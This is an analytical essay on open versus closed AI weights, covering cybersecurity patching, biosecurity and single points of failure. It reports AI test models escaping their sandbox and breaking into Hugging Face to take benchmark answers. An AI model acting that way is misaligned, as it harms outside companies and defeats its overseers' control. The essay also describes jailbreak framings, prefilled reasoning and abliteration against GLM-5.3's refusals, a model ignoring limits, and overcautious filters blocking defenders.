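Suppose a software maker publishes a fix, and attackers use it to find the flaw it repairs. The table shows the share of machines still vulnerable when the attackers' exploit is ready, for three hypothetical rates of installing the fix.

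| How quickly people install the fix | Exploit ready after 30 days | Exploit ready after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining machines each week | 5% | 97% |
| Half every three and a half days | 0.3% | 94% |
| Half every day | Almost none | 79% |

When attackers took a month to build an exploit, most people could install fixes slowly and still be safe. Once it takes eight hours, installing fixes twice as fast halves the time people are exposed, but nearly all of them are still exposed at first. In April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that people hadn't yet fixed.

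Automatic updates help defenders a lot. If half of the unpatched copies of a browser update each day, less than 1 percent are still vulnerable after a week. Protection has to grow faster than the number of attackers, and automatic updates make this much easier for browsers than for pump controllers, which each utility has to fix for itself.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that anyone can upload. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion by a swarm of AI agents, which carried out many thousands of actions from short-lived computing environments. The company's computers process uploads automatically, and a malicious dataset used two weaknesses in that process to run its own code on one of them. The agents then took control of that computer, collected credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

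Hugging Face also used AI to catch the break-in. A language model was already separating real signals from noise in the company's security alerts, and several alerts taken together revealed it. People still had to respond. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

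The security team then had a log of more than 17,000 events. They needed to know what had happened and in what order, which credentials the intruder had touched, and which actions were decoys. They first gave the log to frontier models through commercial hosted services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

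The team instead ran the analysis with GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. It took hours, and Hugging Face says such work usually takes days. The company closed the entry point, rebuilt the compromised machines, and replaced the affected credentials. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the intruder was its own AI. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn real software flaws into exploits. To find the models' maximum ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and left off the filters it uses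 in its public services.

The models were supposed to reach only a server that supplied software packages. They found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server to get onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke in to take them from its production database.

### What the rescue proves

Supporters of open weights used the case to argue for them. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called it a clear example of how open models make cyber defense easier. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, whose business depends on open-source AI, said, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

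Open weights didn't cause this attack and wouldn't have prevented it. The attacking models belonged to a closed developer that had deliberately reduced their safeguards.

GLM-5.2 sped up the investigation after the intrusion was discovered. Saving a few days can matter a great deal when an intruder has working credentials. But people sometimes describe the case as though the model had stopped an attack that nothing else could have stopped, which would be a larger benefit.

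GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used, was also well behind the frontier. CAISI judged it about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 could still reconstruct the actions of much stronger models because reading a log is easier than breaking into a company. The team had lacked a model that would do the work at all. This is encouraging for defenders, but it supports giving them models several months old more than it supports publishing the newest weights.

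Two other arrangements might have worked as well. A provider could have approved Hugging Face in advance for a less restricted hosted service. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic both required organizations to register before using their models that were best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A developer could also have supplied a private copy under contract, which would fit Hugging Face's advice that defenders have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. Hugging Face adds that its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

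The best argument this case provides for holding weights, rather than only using a hosted model, is that the holder can keep sensitive data private. The log referred to credentials the intruder had stolen, and Hugging Face kept them inside the company by running the model on its own machines. If it had successfully sent the log to OpenAI, it would have given information about those credentials to the company whose models had stolen them. OpenAI meant no harm, but a victim can't know in advance who the attacker is, so it is valuable to have a model whose inputs no outside company can read.

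Hugging Face also had the hardware to run GLM-5.2, which many victims would lack. In a comment on the disclosure, one reader asked whether a small company could do the same analysis with a much smaller model or would need an expensive server. A dentist whose records a gang has encrypted is unlikely to set up a large language model right away. He will need a security firm or a hosted service, regardless of who is allowed to download the weights.

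Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that had already refused to help. This is a strong objection to a ban, but it has little bearing on whether Z.AI should publish its next model, because a government can leave existing downloads alone and still want tests before another release.

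Willison is right that overcautious safeguards have a downside. Anthropic's Fable 5 did not proofread his article about the incident and passed the request to a less capable model. He blames such restrictions partly on the American government's threat of export controls. If a provider's filters can't distinguish honest users from attackers, honest users have a good reason to download a different model.

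### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. The company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During the delay, it gave selected launch partners access. Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who believed no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as the reason for such a delay.

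On September 29, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared the model with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release in April because of its hacking ability. On a benchmark of flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance.

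In a harder internal test, models had to take full control of a program. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent of a random sample of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had no successes. Even a low success rate is a concern because a criminal running the model on his own machines can keep trying.

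In another experiment, a researcher used GLM-5.3 to look for new flaws. The model worked for about a day and needed less than an hour of the researcher's attention. It found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

The tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards produced the most worrying results. The model refused a plain request to carry out an attack, but it cooperated 64 percent of the time when the testers presented the attack as an authorized exercise, and 92 percent of the time when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning for it. After they altered the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse, a technique called abliteration, it cooperated every time.

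Abliteration lowered the refusal rate on general tests of harmful requests from above 90 percent to between 2 and 12 percent, with little loss of ability. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Anthropic's first attempt took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost around $4,400. Attackers can avoid that expense because several developers posted altered versions within days of the launch. The first two tricks didn't work on Claude models with their safeguards in place, and outsiders can't abliterate Claude because they don't have its weights.

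The safeguard tests simulated an attack without running any code, so they measured whether the model would help, not whether the attack would have worked. Matching Mythos Preview meant matching a model from April. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models at hacking, though its comparison included some available only to vetted users.

GLM-5.3 is further behind at carrying out a whole attack. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security firm, gave it 13 simulated attacks with many dependent steps. It refused none of them and completed three at least once. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different assessment. AISI had found a similar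 pattern in GLM-5.2, whose lag was longer on whole networks than on short tasks.

Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which can help it notice what has changed. Memory probably helps much less with a flaw that was always there, since the remembered version has the same flaw, or with a pump manufacturer's private code, which the model has never seen. GLM-5.3 will therefore probably be somewhat less useful on real targets, to both defenders and attackers, than its scores on planted flaws suggest.

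In other tests, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so. This is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, because a hospital that lets a model work on its live network needs the model to stay within limits, while a criminal may not care what else the model breaks.

Z.AI said it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore already had the starting point for a model close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Most holders lack the data, chips and skill to do that training, but a state might have them. ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, an interview with the security researcher Joshua Saxe, discusses how states could turn open models such as GLM and Kimi into cyberweapons through such training.

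Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with open ones and was considering a stock market listing, so it had a commercial reason to publish these findings, just as Hugging Face had a reason to publicize its rescue. But the measurements are probably sound, because CAISI's assessment broadly agrees with Anthropic's on capability and Irregular also found that the model refused nothing. Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the abilities available to malicious actors is also plausible, but laboratory tests can't determine how much harm results.

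### Attacks so far

In June, intelligence leaders of the Five Eyes countries warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has been much less alarmed. In an April episode of his podcast, *Interconnects*, he described the reaction to Mythos as misguided fearmongering about open weights.

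Blanco returned to the subject on October 6, more than a month after Z.AI had published GLM-5.3's weights. He found little public evidence that anything had changed, and he said nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He inferred that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos, the world would have had more incidents but would have been roughly fine. He acknowledged that he still had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years. He also said that most of the known attacks involving AI had been publicly attributed to closed models.

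That record is heavily biased, however. The provider of a hosted model can see its customers' requests and report on the criminals among them. Nobody keeps such a record for a model that a gang runs on its own machines. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events and still couldn't tell which model had attacked it, and the public found out because OpenAI came forward. If a gang had used downloaded weights, the case might never have been solved, and it would be missing from every count.

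In July, the security company Sysdig described Jadepuffer as the first fully autonomous ransomware attack in the real world. Forlini doesn't name the model behind it, so counting the attack as evidence for or against open weights would be a guess.

Lambert's evidence still counts against the prediction that publishing a model like GLM-5.3 leads to catastrophe within weeks. If criminals had used it to shut down hospitals across a continent, people would have noticed the shutdowns even if nobody could identify the model. The absence of such a disaster is much weaker evidence against a gradual rise in ordinary attacks, or against a state breaking into power stations and waiting to use that access.

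Saxe, who spent four years at Meta and founded its team for testing frontier models' hacking abilities, doesn't fully agree with either side. The ChinaTalk interview covers why AI has so far favored defenders. But in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that GLM-5.2, a weaker model that anyone could download, was a more urgent problem than Mythos, a stronger one that Anthropic kept private. He cites CrowdStrike and Google reports that attackers already use AI to write malicious software and one-off scripts. He expects open models to help attackers search privately for unknown flaws and run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision.

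Despite this, he wants the discussion to move beyond denying attackers access to frontier models. This makes sense for GLM-5.2, since no policy can undo its release, but developers can still delay unreleased models.

### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave it only to selected defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This is the best evidence so far that capable AI helps defense, and it didn't require publishing any weights.

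The head start lasted less than five months, until Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights and attackers could download a model about as good at building exploits. In Commey's model, even quick defenders facing slow adversaries have only about a 50% chance of finishing within four months.

The more than 10,000 flaws found may not all have been fixed, and the fixes may not have reached every vulnerable machine. Suppose a company's systems contain ten of these flaws, and each has a 95 percent chance of being repaired in time. If the repairs are independent, the chance that at least one flaw remains is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, and an intruder may need only one. The share of vulnerable machines that have received the fixes would be a much better measure of a defender-first program than the number of discoveries, but it is much harder to collect because the machines belong to thousands of organizations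 that have no obligation to report.

Z.AI's two-week delay was far shorter. At the slowest rate in the table above, a quarter of machines would still be vulnerable after two weeks, even if every fix had been ready on the first day. Launch partners could use that time to learn what the model could do and perhaps secure their own systems. A water utility that first read about GLM-5.3 on August 14 had almost no chance of securing its systems in time.

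Programs like Glasswing also leave people out. Someone has to choose which defenders to trust, and large companies are easier to vet than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. Delangue argued that open models are the fastest way to put defensive tools in everyone's hands, "not just the biggest companies." He has a point about speed, because downloading a model requires no application or approval.

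But publishing weights also makes them available to every attacker on the same day. A provider could instead include the volunteer by letting her register and giving her someone to call when a filter blocks legitimate work. According to Kumari, Anthropic itself argued that defenders need capable AI as these abilities spread. If Anthropic and other providers are slow to give defenders this access, the case for publishing weights becomes stronger, because some defenders would in practice have no other way to get capable AI.

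### Do many inspectors make weights safer?

Programmers have long said that with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow, meaning that when anyone can read a program's code, somebody will notice each flaw and somebody will know how to fix it. Zuckerberg cites the record of open-source software as evidence for spreading AI.

Open-source software offers mixed evidence on whether openness helps defenders. In 2014, two teams independently discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. The flaw had been in released versions for two years, even though the code was public. The discovery of a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, is stronger evidence for openness. In 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his machine were taking about half a second too long. He could trace the cause because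 he could examine the software, and he reported the backdoor before it had spread widely.

Letting anyone inspect a program doesn't guarantee that someone competent will. OpenSSL had millions of users, most of whom reasonably assumed that someone else was checking it, which is the free riding that Varian's model predicts. AI could help a lot, because a model can read the dull parts of a program that no volunteer wants to read. But this requires only open code and hosted access to a good model, not open weights.

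Weights are much harder to inspect than code. An engineer can see the flaw in the line of code that caused Heartbleed, but nobody can tell why GLM-5.3 refuses one request and accepts another by reading a few of its billions of numbers. Inspectors mostly learn about a model by testing its behavior. With the weights, they can also do things like measure how easily someone can remove the refusals, and no provider can cut them off for publishing an embarrassing result. Irregular tested the same files that Z.AI had released to everyone.

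Open-source software and open weights differ greatly, however, in what happens after an inspector finds a flaw. Heartbleed endangered OpenSSL's own users, so they wanted the repaired version once they heard about it. Anthropic showed that GLM-5.3's refusals could easily be removed, a weakness that endangers the potential victims of the model's users. Z.AI could publish a more robust model, but a criminal would keep the old one because that weakness is what makes it useful to him.

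The many-inspectors argument carries over better to faults that harm the holder. A bank that runs an open model wants to know if the model has a backdoor or ignores its instructions, and will gladly switch to a corrected version.

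## Whether the argument holds for biological weapons

When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, it can send the same fix to every copy of the browser at almost no extra cost. A vaccine against a new virus, by contrast, has to pass trials, win approval, be manufactured and reach each person separately. More holders of frontier weights may therefore design many more defenses without protecting people much better.

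### Defenses that somebody has to make

Moderna finalized the design of its Covid vaccine in about two days in January 2020, after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later. By the end of 2021, more than half the world's people had received a dose of a Covid vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. If a thousand more laboratories had held a model that could design the vaccine in an hour, the first injections would have come about two days sooner.

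AI could also help with the slower steps, for instance by planning trials or finding faults in a production line. But only a few regulators and manufacturers carry out those steps, and a hosted service or a private copy would serve them just as well as published weights.

Attackers face physical obstacles too. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, and a downloaded model can't supply the first two. But a contagious pathogen copies itself from person to person, so an attacker may have to succeed only once, while defenders must make a dose for everyone they want to protect. In software, by contrast, defenders can distribute copies of a fix at almost no cost. Poisons and diseases that don't pass between people don't give attackers the advantage of contagion, so they are less likely to cause a catastrophe.

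This makes it very hard for each attempt's chance of success to fall faster than the number of holders rises, as the argument requires. Suppose a country needs 300 days to respond to an outbreak, and having ten times as many holders cuts the design stage from 30 days to one. The whole response then takes about a tenth less time, but if each holder is as likely to attack as before, the expected number of attempts is ten times as high.

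### Four advantages for attackers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found that attackers have an advantage over defenders in biology. Casey Aveggio and colleagues published the study at the research organization RAND in August 2025. The blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes their five comparisons, four of which favor the attacker.

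Pathogens spread faster than people can develop and distribute vaccines, and making a dangerous pathogen costs far less than defending against it. Defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known human pathogens and modified versions of them, while an attacker needs only one. Attackers can also keep trying after repeated failures, and a single success could be disastrous.

An earlier RAND report (2024) estimated that a university laboratory might recreate a dangerous virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine against it could cost more than $1 billion. This ratio of 10,000 to 1 is somewhat misleading, because the smaller figure is the extra cost to a laboratory that already has equipment and trained staff. A terrorist group starting from nothing would pay much more.

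The claim about failure also needs qualifying, because an attacker whose plot fails may be in prison or dead, and an outbreak that gets past the first defenses may still die out. Defenders don't need a separate measure for each of the 1,500 pathogens, since clean air helps against many of them.

Defenders compare favorably with attackers only in access to tools and knowledge. Governments, universities and drug companies have more money, better laboratories and open scientific exchange, while attackers have to work in secret. Aveggio and colleagues were not writing mainly about AI, but publishing a very capable model would weaken this advantage more than any other. The cult Aum Shinrikyo also tried to use botulinum toxin, and RAND attributes the failure to the cult's poor understanding of the bacterium that makes it. A model might have corrected that misunderstanding.

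Attackers may not always have the advantage. According to *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance (Pt. 1)*, Amodei expects open weights to be especially dangerous in biology, but he has also written that future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense.

### Does Zuckerberg exempt biology?

In the text republished by Open Forum, Wroe wrote that Zuckerberg had "exempted biological threats" from his balance-of-power strategy. The only Zuckerberg text Wroe names is a newspaper article, so his description is worth checking against the longer essay that Meta published.

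In the essay, Zuckerberg says that although strategies vary, society must generally keep its defenders stronger than those who would do harm. He appears to include biology in this, since he names bioterrorism alongside cybersecurity. He then asks for "additional humility" about biological and chemical risks because history offers little guidance on how likely they are, and proposes three measures.

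The first is that labs should continue reducing these risks in their models. This is an exception to his main argument, because elsewhere in the essay he warns that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads to centralization, and a model that won't help with pathogens restricts them in this way. Developers who release open weights may also be unable to keep these risks low, since people can retrain the model.

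His second measure is to limit the production and distribution of harmful materials, because he expects it to be "easier to regulate and control physical components than the spread of knowledge". This differs from his general argument because it relies on laws, inspectors and suppliers, and would work equally well however many holders of frontier weights there were. The third measure, faster approval of new treatments by the US Food and Drug Administration and other regulators, fits his general argument better because it would let more of the medicines that people invent with AI reach patients in time.

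Wroe is therefore right that Zuckerberg doesn't rely on universal access to make biology safe, though "exempted" is too strong because he still wants society's defenders to be stronger than its attackers. Zuckerberg doesn't claim that if everyone had a superintelligent virologist, the good ones would cancel out the bad ones, although he makes that kind of claim about lawyers and hackers.

He also notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble with them, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. He would adjust the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. The record suggests that few skilled people want to do this, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if many more people had the skill. If 100,000 people could carry out an attack and one in ten million would want to, the expected number of attackers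 would be 0.01. If a model made 100 million people capable, the expected number would be ten. Waiting for harmful cases is also a poor plan for published weights, because the first case might be a pandemic and the developer couldn't withdraw the model in response.

### What happened when novices used models

Experiments can partly answer whether a model can supply the missing skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. About half were randomly assigned to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. For eight weeks in the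 summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain the difference.

Other results slightly favored the people with models. Of these, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of people without models, a difference just short of statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean that models reduced success, to 2.62 times.

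The trial's failure to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none, because so few people finished that it could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, which removed some of the hardest obstacles. But they had only four hours of training in using the models, and some barely used them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because watching someone's hands teaches laboratory technique better than reading instructions does. A determined group could practice for much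 longer and could include someone who already knew how to work with cells.

The trial's most important limitation is that it tested models from mid-2025, so it can't show what a 2026 model would add, let alone a 2027 one. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and mention newer systems trained for biology and tools that automate laboratory work. The trial does give good reason to doubt that high scores on written tests translate directly into laboratory skill.

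Written tests do suggest that models give more help. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. They also cite a developer's trial in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon, though earlier trials had found little or no effect. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also reports that controlled trials have found significantly stronger results from people with modest scientific backgrounds.

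Five people in the trial by Hong and colleagues completed the core tasks with only the internet and a well-stocked laboratory. If lack of knowledge doesn't stop everyone, who has access to the materials and the laboratory matters a great deal.

### What a developer concluded about its own models

In June 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5. The company uses two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known biological or chemical weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It crosses the second if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

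Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed the first threshold, though it said it was difficult to be fully confident. It judged that the model fell short of the second threshold, but much less clearly than earlier models had. It expected Mythos 5 to speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Opus 5 in July. It did so again for Mythos 5.1 in September, with "some uncertainty" about the second.

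These are Anthropic's reports about its own products. The company has a commercial reason to find a model safe enough to sell, and a political reason to find such models too dangerous to give away. Treating a model as dangerous as a precaution also doesn't show that it has made a novice dangerous. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes the evidence behind the September judgment. Most of that evidence comes from exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, few enough that one unusually good or bad participant could change the result.

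If the judgment about the first threshold is right, the model's safeguards matter a lot. Anthropic blocks dangerous requests as they arrive, vets customers who need exemptions, monitors use, and protects the weights against theft. Publishing the weights would remove all of these safeguards. Anthropic thinks that even if the weights aren't published, a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Each additional holder would give such a state another target.

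Some of this capability may already be public. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI released models with extra precautions because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Open models trail closed ones by roughly half a year in general ability, so people have probably been able to download similarly capable models since early 2026, though general ability doesn't show how much information about pathogens they contain. No biological catastrophe has followed. That is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because a rare attack that takes long preparation could easily take more than a few months to appear.

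Developers can leave pathogen data out of a model's training, and researchers are trying to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a way to alter the weights of models trained on genetic sequences so that ordinary retraining is less effective at recovering their abilities with viruses. If something similar worked for general models, developers could publish them for cybersecurity and ordinary science at much lower risk. But the method only makes ordinary retraining less effective, and a published model would have to resist every retraining method that anyone later invents.

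### Could physical defenses make wide knowledge tolerable?

Pluralists can reply that dangerous knowledge will spread whatever happens to frontier weights. Many of the relevant tools are small, specialized models that design proteins or predict how genetic changes affect an organism. In one survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23 percent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open. In another survey, only 3 percent of 375 tools had any safeguards. Pluralists would focus on restricting access to materials and strengthening public health, so that an attacker who knows how to make a weapon still can't make one, or can't do much damage with it.

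The most developed of these controls is screening by companies that make DNA to order, which can check each order against known dangerous sequences before filling it. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) presents SecureDNA, a free, automated service whose developers say it could handle all the world's orders. They expect screening to prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years, although advances in protein design will gradually weaken it. A bigger obstacle than the software is that governments have hesitated to require screening, partly because doing so could put their own companies at a disadvantage. A buyer refused by one company can look for another that doesn't screen.

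Controls could also apply to data and equipment. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends enforcing existing protections for materials and equipment and improving disease surveillance. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a proposal for tiered access that would let only legitimate scientists use the biological data most open to misuse. This resembles the case for restricting weights, but applies to data.

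The table gives rough estimates for the main defenses, based on how long comparable work usually takes and assuming that governments pay for it.

| Defense | What exists now | What remains, and how long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Working software, which many suppliers don't have to use | Laws that bind every supplier: one to three years in a willing country, much longer worldwide |
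| Protective masks | Products already on sale | Stockpiles for essential workers: one to two years |
| Disease surveillance | Partial coverage, mostly in richer countries | Routine detection of unfamiliar pathogens: several years |
| Clean indoor air | Filters and ventilation already on sale | Installation in most shared buildings: a decade or more |
| Vaccine for a new disease | About eleven months to authorization for Covid | The 100 days that vaccine funders have set as a goal: unproven |
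| Drugs that work against many viruses | Few | New drugs often take about ten years |

Some of these defenses make the others more useful. Suppose 100 people have a new virus when work on a vaccine begins, and the number of new infections doubles every week. After 100 days, new infections reach about two million a week. If masks and clean air slow the doubling time to three weeks, they reach about 2,700 a week. A vaccine that arrives on day 100 can then prevent nearly all the harm, and hospitals will have kept working.

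Such measures could also discourage attacks. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, notes that experts widely expect biological attackers to act covertly, and that the usual means of deterrence will be inadequate. Having more rivals with equally good models does little to deter an attack if none of them knows whom to punish. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) at Harvard instead propose the approach named in their title, *Deterrence by Resilience*. An attacker who expects an outbreak to die out quickly has less to gain from starting one, whether or not anyone could trace it.

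These are good reasons to build the defenses, but they don't show that more holders make people safer. Suppose the defenses cut each attempt's chance of causing a catastrophe to a twentieth of what it was. If publishing the weights multiplies the number of capable attackers by a hundred, the expected number of catastrophes is still five times as high as before. If it multiplies them by ten, the expected number is half as high, but it would have been a twentieth with the same defenses and no publication. As in the philosophy Buterin calls d/acc, the defenses can make wide access bearable once they are in place, but most will take far longer to build than the half-year or so by which open models trail closed ones.

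Keeping frontier biology behind a provider's filters also hinders defenders. Anthropic sends some biology requests to a weaker model, and it acknowledged that Fable 5's filters needed to be more precise when it released the model. A public health laboratory investigating a strange outbreak could be refused help, as Hugging Face was when it investigated a break-in. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics and treatments, and the people doing that work need models that will discuss pathogens. Anthropic was setting up access to Mythos 5's biological abilities for vetted users. A government could arrange private copies, under strict security, for laboratories that can't depend on an American company. There are few enough of these laboratories to vet individually.

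## Whether more holders remove single points of failure

The industry letter of July 2026 warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops the whole system, like the only bridge into a town. Pluralists propose spreading frontier weights among more holders, which is much like building a second bridge. But a second copy helps with only some of the different things that can go wrong with a frontier model.

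A provider's service can go down because of a power cut or a faulty update. The provider can withdraw access by choice or because a government orders it to. A state or an insider whom users wouldn't trust can take control of the provider while the service keeps running. A thief can copy the weights. And the model can have a hidden flaw, such as a backdoor or a kind of software bug that it always misses.

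### One survivor or one leak

Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten holders has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent outages that last all year, and one working holder can serve everybody, people lose access to the model only if all ten fail. The chance of that is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion.

Now suppose that 5 percent is the chance that any given holder's weights are stolen. If one theft is enough to do harm, the risk with ten holders is the chance that at least one loses the weights, 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Going from one holder to ten therefore makes a total outage almost impossible but a theft eight times as likely. If each holder counts as a separate route to the model, as in Commey's calculations, the average wait for the first theft falls from nearly twenty years to about two.

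Whether more providers reduce the risk from capture depends on the captor's goal. With ten providers, a state that wants to censor the model's answers has to capture all ten, because users can switch to any it doesn't control. An insider who wants to use the model to break into other companies' computers needs only one. Ten providers therefore give plotters ten chances to find a corruptible executive, although the other nine may be able to resist the attack.

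The outage figure is also too optimistic, because one surviving holder probably couldn't do the work of ten. If people need at least eight of the ten to keep running, the chance that too few do is about 1.2 percent.

### Failures that reach every holder

Engineers call one fault that disables several supposedly independent systems a common-cause failure. Suppose that a tenth of each holder's failures are of this kind, so that every year there is a 0.5 percent chance that all holders fail together. With *n* holders, the chance of total failure is:

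0.005 + 0.995 × *q*^*n*

Here *q* is each holder's chance of failing independently of the others, about 4.5 percent. As *n* rises, the second term approaches zero while the first stays constant.

| Holders | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared | At least one theft, if thefts are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% | 10% |
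| 3 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 14% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 0.50% | 40% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 0.50% | 99% |

When some failures hit all holders at once, adding a second holder removes most of the risk of a total outage, and holders after the third make hardly any difference. The risk of at least one theft, however, keeps rising with each added holder. Shared causes reduce that risk only slightly. With ten holders, it is still about 37 percent if a tenth of thefts hit all of them at once.

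A government order can be a common cause of failure, and so can a flaw in a file that every holder has downloaded. Under a classic result in computer science, a network needs at least 3*f* + 1 machines to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so ten machines can cope with three. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that this rule assumes independent failures, an unsafe assumption when the machines are language models from one family. A bias in the training data or a weakness to a certain prompt could make all ten fail in the same way.

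In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, an AI company that signed the industry letter, uses two disasters to argue for open weights. They are the 1970 corn blight in the United States and the faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed millions of computers. Both show what happens when everyone depends on the same thing. But thousands of organizations were running their own copies of CrowdStrike's software, and thousands of farmers had planted corn with the same genetic weakness, so having more farmers plant it would not have helped.

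Downloaded weights offer some protection against accidents like the CrowdStrike outage. They stay the same until their holder changes them, so a developer can't break every copy with one bad update. For the same reason, the developer can't repair every copy if the fault was there from the start.

### Why holders end up with the same model

Only independently made models count as backups against a hidden flaw, because copies of a model share its flaws. But holders may choose the same model even when they are free to choose different ones.

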